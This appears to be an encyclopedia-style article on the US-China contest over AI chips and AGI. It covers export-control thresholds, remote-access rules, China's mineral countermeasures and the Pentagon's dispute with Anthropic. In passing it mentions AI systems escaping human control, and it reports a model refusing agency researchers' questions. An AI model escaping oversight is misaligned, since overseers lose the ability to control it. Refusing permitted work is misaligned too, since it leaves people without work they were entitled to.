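# The race between states for AI compute and artificial general intelligence

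## Compute, AGI and the states that compete for them

The United States and China are competing over advanced artificial intelligence and the chips used to train it. Since 2022 Washington has restricted the sale of the best chips to China, and China has been working on replacements. Many officials, company heads and scholars call this a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump says, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and argue that racing is a mistake.

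### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues set the standard at the level of the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, contains a separate definition from each contributor. Most of these include human-level performance or better over a general range of tasks, with some autonomy. The differences matter in practice because two officials who agree that AGI is close may have quite different systems in mind. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, while 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates since then have given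 considerably earlier dates.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though in 2026 the US government also uses "super intelligence" loosely to mean AI in general. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly if AI systems came to do most AI research, because each generation would help build a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues see an early sign of it in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a lead of a few months in AI might matter far more to governments than the same lead in ships or aircraft.

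### Why training takes compute, and how much

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. For at least a decade, the performance of this method, deep learning, has steadily improved with more data and compute. A finished model also needs compute each time somebody uses it. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and half for serving users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

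Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model as frontier. Suppose the developer wants it done in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, on Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022 and has become the common unit of the field. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Chinese data centre, equates 81,000 H100s with 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so one H100 does about 1.98 × 10¹⁵. On the 16-bit numbers common in training it manages half of that. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so assume that the developer gets 40% of the rated speed:

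10²⁶ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,500 chips

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw up to 23 megawatts during the run. A working site needs more power than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s and ran on 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the run would draw about 36 megawatts, as much as some 28,000 American homes. The same work would take nearly twice the power on the older Huawei chips at Horinger.

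This is no longer a large run by industry standards. According to Epoch AI, the biggest single site reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. But 32,500 chips are still expensive, come from a handful of factories, and need a site with a power line and a cooling plant. Algorithms and data can cross a border on a disk, but a data centre stays in place, and analysts can watch it being built. Epoch AI dated the opening of Horinger's buildings from satellite images, using the blur of spinning fans on the cooling towers and, in one case, the cars parked out front. Several governments therefore believe that compute, unlike the other ingredients of AI, is something a state can count and deny to others.

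The belief holds better for national totals than for any single project. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Even the low figure would be enough for nearly nine runs of this size at once. The amount of compute worth denying also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

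### The supply chain and who can block it

The United States leads in chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon, which design their own, supply much of the rest. All three companies are subject to American export law. China's main designer is Huawei, whose most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI.

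Chip factories use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the finest patterns require. The Dutch government can therefore block exports of these machines by refusing a licence, and Washington also has leverage because they contain American parts. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce equivalent machines until after 2030. Until then, Chinese factories must use older equipment, which limits them to roughly the 5-nanometre class (the label names a generation of chips, and smaller numbers are newer).

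Fabrication, the step of making the chips, is the narrowest point in the supply chain. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The best mass-production process at SMIC, its Chinese counterpart, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest generation uses. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins processor and memory on a common base. Advanced wafers and packaging, both of which TSMC supplies, are two of the three scarce components that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks; the third is memory. Taiwan's government could stop fabrication at TSMC, and the US government could in effect do the same, since TSMC depends on American equipment and software.

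High-bandwidth memory is a stack of ordinary memory dies placed right beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, so South Korea and the United States can withhold it. China's CXMT has begun production, but Epoch AI treats memory as the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Withheld parts can still get through. When analysts took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms.

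Data centres are easier to obtain. Any country with land, power and a supply of chips can host one, and its government can refuse the permit. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This gives the US government a say over who may rent that compute, wherever the data centres are.

Electricity comes last. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's load, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. No foreign government can easily switch off a large country's grid, so a state's position at this stage depends on how fast it can add power. China is well placed because it already has enormous generating capacity.

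China also controls a choke point, which it has used to bargain with the United States. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronics, and in 2025 it curbed shipments to American customers. The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI* recounts that in a truce that October, the United States agreed to suspend some of its technology restrictions for a year in return for renewed access to these metals.

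### Why Taiwan matters

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and neither China nor the United States could soon replace what the island makes. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a Taiwanese industry of more than 300 companies that covers design, fabrication, packaging and testing, so factories elsewhere would not be enough. In an exercise reported in RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, US officials and industry representatives played through the disruption that a Chinese attempt at unification would cause and found generally no good short-term options. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over the island would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

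China shares this weakness. In an October 2026 study that traces chips through the two economies, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in semiconductor supply as the United States. An economic model cannot settle whether that exposure restrains Beijing.

### How the world's compute is divided

No state publishes a full count of its AI compute, so estimates depend on what the analyst chooses to add up. For its newest figures, from October 2026, Epoch AI followed chips through customs records and added China's own production. An older Epoch AI count sums the performance of known clusters. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures the power capacity of data centres, including those that companies have announced. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, gives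 a figure much more favourable to China, which *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites.

| Source | What it counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing power of chips delivered | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI | Performance of known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| *AI climate trajectories* | Power capacity, built and announced | 2030 | 73% | 5% |
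| CAICT | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 2025 or earlier | 31% | 39% |

The CAICT figure is hard to believe if it refers to the same thing as the others. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 39% of that would be 6.7 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, gives two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on the needs of Chinese AI models. Both are about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The 5% figure for 2030 is probably too low, because it relies on public announcements and Chinese companies announce less. Federal Reserve staff (2026) left China out of their own chart of planned clusters because they lacked information, and they treat counts of its existing clusters as lower bounds.

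The customs count is therefore the best of the four, and smuggling is its main uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 4% of Stanford's world total. Even if the customs count missed all of them, China's share would still be well under a fifth. The American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

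### The countries in between

All other countries share the rest, somewhat under a fifth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems over the internet. Renting computing power on chips in another country is called remote access, and it has made a few smaller states important to both powers.

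Malaysia is the clearest case. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all announced large investments there, and so many data centres have been built in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, that the two now form one data-centre region. Chinese firms also rent compute there. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and that three sites in Johor held about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. Chips also move on from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other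 countries, and for any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The training run above would take more than ten years on 760 H100s.

The Gulf states offer money and energy. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia came under American chip licensing in 2023, according to the compute researcher Lennart Heim in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Both have very large plans, though it is difficult to say how large. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a vendor's ranking, credits the Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Stanford HAI counts in the whole world, so most of that capacity must not yet be built. The war in Iran has since made investment in the region less certain.

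### What the competition could lead to

The security dilemma, an idea from the study of strategy, recurs throughout the debate. It arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. All of them can end up worse off even though none intended to attack.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival. Some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to gain one, and others doubt it.

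The mere possibility may be enough to set off the dilemma, since governments act on what they fear a rival is about to achieve. Opinion divides four ways on what a state should do about it. Some want the United States to keep its lead and deny China the chips it could use to catch up. Others would rather sell chips widely, so that the world builds on American technology and continues to depend on it. A third group, which includes Rendall and colleagues, holds that racing defeats its own purpose, because a state that races may lose, provoke a war, or build something nobody can control. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction think states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

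## How the United States restricts China's access to AI chips

A company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese buyer needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce, and the department will not grant one for the most advanced chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, decides on applications and investigates breaches. Its regulations list goods, software and technology, each with a classification number and the destinations that require a licence. Advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory come under 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090.

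How the bureau treats licence applications matters as much as the list. For some goods it applies a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve it. For others it decides case by case. Officials can therefore open or close a market without changing the list. They can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence.

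The bureau also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies and institutions. Suppliers generally need a licence to send a listed company anything the regulations cover, including parts that other buyers in the same country can get without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Listed companies can get around the restrictions by setting up new companies, which costs little. In September 2025 the bureau extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that rule in November as part of the truce with China.

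TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which TSMC uses. In 2020 the United States used the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a foreign-made chip controlled under export classification 3A090 also stays under American control after it is built into a foreign server.

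### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, the regulations use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Nvidia's datasheets already count both, so one can just multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length. But Nvidia often advertises a doubled rate, which the chip reaches when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. The regulations use the ordinary rate.

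A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 in both cases. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. The main threshold is 4,800. The H100 and H200 score more than three times that, and the H20 scores about half.

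| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (for China) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 (for China) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

Nvidia designed each of its China chips around the rule in force at the time. The first version, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by reducing the data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second without lowering the processing performance. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the transfer rate criterion, and Nvidia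 needed a licence to sell either chip to China.

The 2023 rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have assembled a powerful machine from many small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more need a licence if their density is 1.6 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more need one if their density is 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so the first test doesn't cover it. If it has the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, as analysts assume, its density is 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold in the second test.

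The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training. The run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 32,500 H100s would take about 217,000 H20s at the same efficiency. But TPP leaves out memory, and the H20 has better memory than the H100, so it was a good chip for serving users even though it was rated as weak under the rule. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each fragment of text for a single user. This takes about 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20.

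### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The controls began on 7 October 2022. They covered chips, as well as the equipment and American staff that Chinese factories needed to make their own advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its equipment controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and introduced new chip thresholds in a companion rule. To curb resale, it also required licences to export chips to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes this as the position until November 2026.

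On 2 December 2024 the bureau extended its licence requirements to high-bandwidth memory. It also created two more foreign direct product rules, which covered foreign-made chipmaking equipment and supplies to certain blacklisted companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, which is much broader than the military aim of 2022. The bureau added 140 names to the Entity List at the same time, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

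The Biden administration published two more rules in its last week. One of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), followed the discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei's processors. It required chip factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they produce for a customer is a restricted AI chip. The presumption does not apply if the bureau has approved the designer, or if a trusted packaging firm confirms that the finished chip is too small to count as one. Before this rule, a front company could tell the factory that its design was for something else.

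The other was the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could have bought freely, countries under arms embargoes almost nothing, and the rest up to a quota. The rule also put the parameters of some advanced models under export control for the first time. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule remained in the regulations, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

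### The H20 ban, and the opening to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The letter cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The earlier limits on total processing performance (TPP) had not covered either kind of bandwidth. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments.

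The ban lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to negotiations over Chinese rare earths. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of these chips to China. But Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and they later discouraged companies from buying it.

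On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The bureau put this into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds the TPP limit.

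An exporter must show that the chip is on sale in the United States, that Chinese orders will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that China will receive no more than half as much computing power from that product as American buyers do. The Chinese buyer must explain how it checks its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that travel from Taiwan to an American laboratory are imports.

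The United States now permits, under conditions, the sale of a chip with nearly seven times the TPP of the one it banned in April 2025. The argument for allowing such sales is that they keep Chinese developers on American technology. Trump still distinguished between the most sophisticated chips and less advanced ones when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. However, sales have not recovered, and *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) describes Nvidia as having lost China's domestic market.

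### The rule of November 2026

These rules all governed where chips went, but Chinese companies found they could rent chips abroad instead. The 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention renting out computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top ten importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of a fifth.

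The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November 2026 and filed the text the next day. Under its terms, it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, which Morrison Foerster confirm happened on 19 November. Some news reports had said it took effect immediately.

Its main novelty is a licence requirement for chips sent to data centres outside the United States. Anyone who ships advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence if they know that it rents, or will rent, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or some twenty other countries under American arms embargoes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. An operator in Johor could therefore rent 700 to a Chinese company without a licence, but not 800. Two sites are counted together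 if they are linked and share their work. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, as does any customer that uses the machines to train models for a Chinese company.

Data-centre operators have duties even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator needs a licence as soon as it starts renting out computing above the limit, because the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer of the hardware. One that already had Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain its checks, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Computing for systems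 that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil for any use, because the bureau sees an unusually high risk that chips sent there will be passed on. The bureau can add countries to this list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved parties.

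Companies with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence in the five countries, provided the supplier sends the bureau a monthly report listing each product, quantity, TPP, destination and user. This gives them a considerable advantage over local competitors. Microsoft can take chips to Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company must apply and wait. The exemption does not cover the rental limit, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent 800 of those H100s to a Chinese company.

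The rule removes some of the ways around the January 2025 presumption for chip factories. Designers based in the five countries, or in any of the countries already under licence, now generally need the bureau's approval before a factory such as TSMC can treat their advanced chips as unrestricted. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers in Israel. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers in response, but does not name them. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

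The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that power, and WilmerHale doubt that existing law covers everything in the rule. The bureau now maintains that some rentals have been illegal since 2023, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past deployments contestable. If a court rejected those claims, the rental limit would be at risk, but the five-country licences would probably survive because they concern shipments of goods, which the bureau has always regulated.

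### Megaspeed, and the dispute between Treasury and Commerce

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau normally drafts chip rules itself and asks other departments for comment. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the departure unprecedented and concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* relays his comments from The Wall Street Journal.

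The two departments had quarrelled over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Chinese firms. American investigators suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. The suspected diversion is separate from the rental, which was widely thought to be legal at the time.

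Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed, but Commerce had stood in the way. Critics also asked why Lutnick had never put the company on the Entity List. Commerce and the Justice Department replied with a joint chronology, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry. The two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

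The chronology shows that Commerce did act, but the complaint that it never used the blacklist, which requires no criminal conviction, remains unanswered. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onward. Malaysia is looking into whether companies re-exported chips from its territory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict controls, resigned during the controversy and returned on 23 November with Trump's help.

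### Bills in Congress

The bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in 2025. The bill would add remote access to the export-control statute, which would remove most of the doubt about the new rule. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not.

One proposal from senators would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, which would make it harder for a president to act alone on sales like that of the H200. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips after export, so that inspectors do not have to rely on paperwork to find out where they went. A third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

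Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats are signalling they will push the administration hard on export controls in the new Congress.

### China's countermeasures

China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, both used in semiconductors. In December 2024, a day after the American rule on memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its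 share of mined antimony is only 36%, so that part of the ban is easier to get around.

Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and it broadened the controls that October. Like the US foreign direct product rule, the October controls covered goods made abroad. Foreign manufacturers would have needed Chinese permission to export goods in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, later that month, and China suspended the October controls and its December 2024 ban.

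China has not dismantled its export controls on critical minerals. Exporters still need ordinary licences and cannot sell to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China can therefore slow shipments without formally breaking the truce, and Washington already complains that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as promised.

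China's Commerce Ministry said that the November 2026 rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. But it did not resume its restrictions on mineral exports. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November, three days before the suspension of the 2024 ban was due to expire, the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The suspension of the rare earth restrictions runs to 10 January. Beijing seems to prefer threatening to restrict minerals over actually doing so, at least while Trump is willing to talk.

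China is also building up other means of pressure. Since April 2026 it has adopted six decrees on how companies with Chinese operations must behave at home and abroad. On 30 November three American agencies warned that some of the rules could expose a firm to seizure of its assets for obeying US sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A chip supplier with a factory in China could therefore be punished by one government for complying with the other. Beijing replied that its rules target no particular country and accused Washington of double standards. The same week it announced that exports of certain walking robots and their parts will require licences from 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, cites Reuters as reporting that selected AI and biotechnology products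 are expected to follow.

As of early December, Xi is expected to meet Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If they do not extend the truce, it will expire on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the data centres' licences fall due.

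## What national-security agencies do to AI development

The chip rules limit what a rival can obtain. Security agencies also affect what American developers build, release and keep secret, mostly by buying models, testing them and helping to guard them, and rarely through legal compulsion.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a February 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, describes what worries these agencies. AGI might give one state a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables all of a rival's defences at once. It might shift power more slowly, by making one country's economy and army far more productive than another's. It might let people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might start acting independently, with nobody fully in control of them. Governments might panic over a rival's progress and start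 a war, even if nobody ever builds AGI.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. A crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would frighten rivals. Secrecy keeps weapon recipes from amateurs, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice that a system is escaping control. Experts also disagree about which problem comes first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which Mitre and Predd helped edit, contributors debate whether the greatest risks come from the murky period before AGI or from the race itself.

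### The Pentagon as a customer

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had already dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google had withdrawn its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Security customers can change how a model behaves as well as who may use it. Anthropic, for example, built a separate version of its Claude models for national-security customers, called Claude Gov, which the company says refuses less often when handling classified material.

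Anthropic's contracts still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

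OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use at the end of February. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and said it had preserved similar limits by tying them to existing law and its own technical safeguards. If that account is right, the two companies differed more about who should make the final decision on the uses they disliked than about which uses those were.

The designation has harmed Anthropic more than the loss of the contract. The $200 million contract was worth about a quarter of one percent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed on Nasdaq in November, a sum reported in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The designation lets the department forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for it. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions, but no court has tested that figure.

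Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and technology, made the department's case on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his argument that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they may not use for weapons development or battlefield management is a supply-chain risk. His list of forbidden uses is broader than the two limits in the court's opinion. In court the department relied on narrower evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people would die if the model refused during a mission.

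Anthropic answers that Congress wrote the law against hostile suppliers, and that a contractor that openly states its terms is not one. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns that the opposite reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complains that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and punished the company for speaking publicly about AI safety.

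The courts have split, partly because the department used two different statutes. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under that statute, found that the department had retaliated against the company for its speech, and issued a permanent injunction. The second, a 2018 procurement law, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law, two to one. The majority held that the law requires no bad intent, that the missing notice was a harmless error, and that the department had acted over a contract term, not over speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also requires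 malice.

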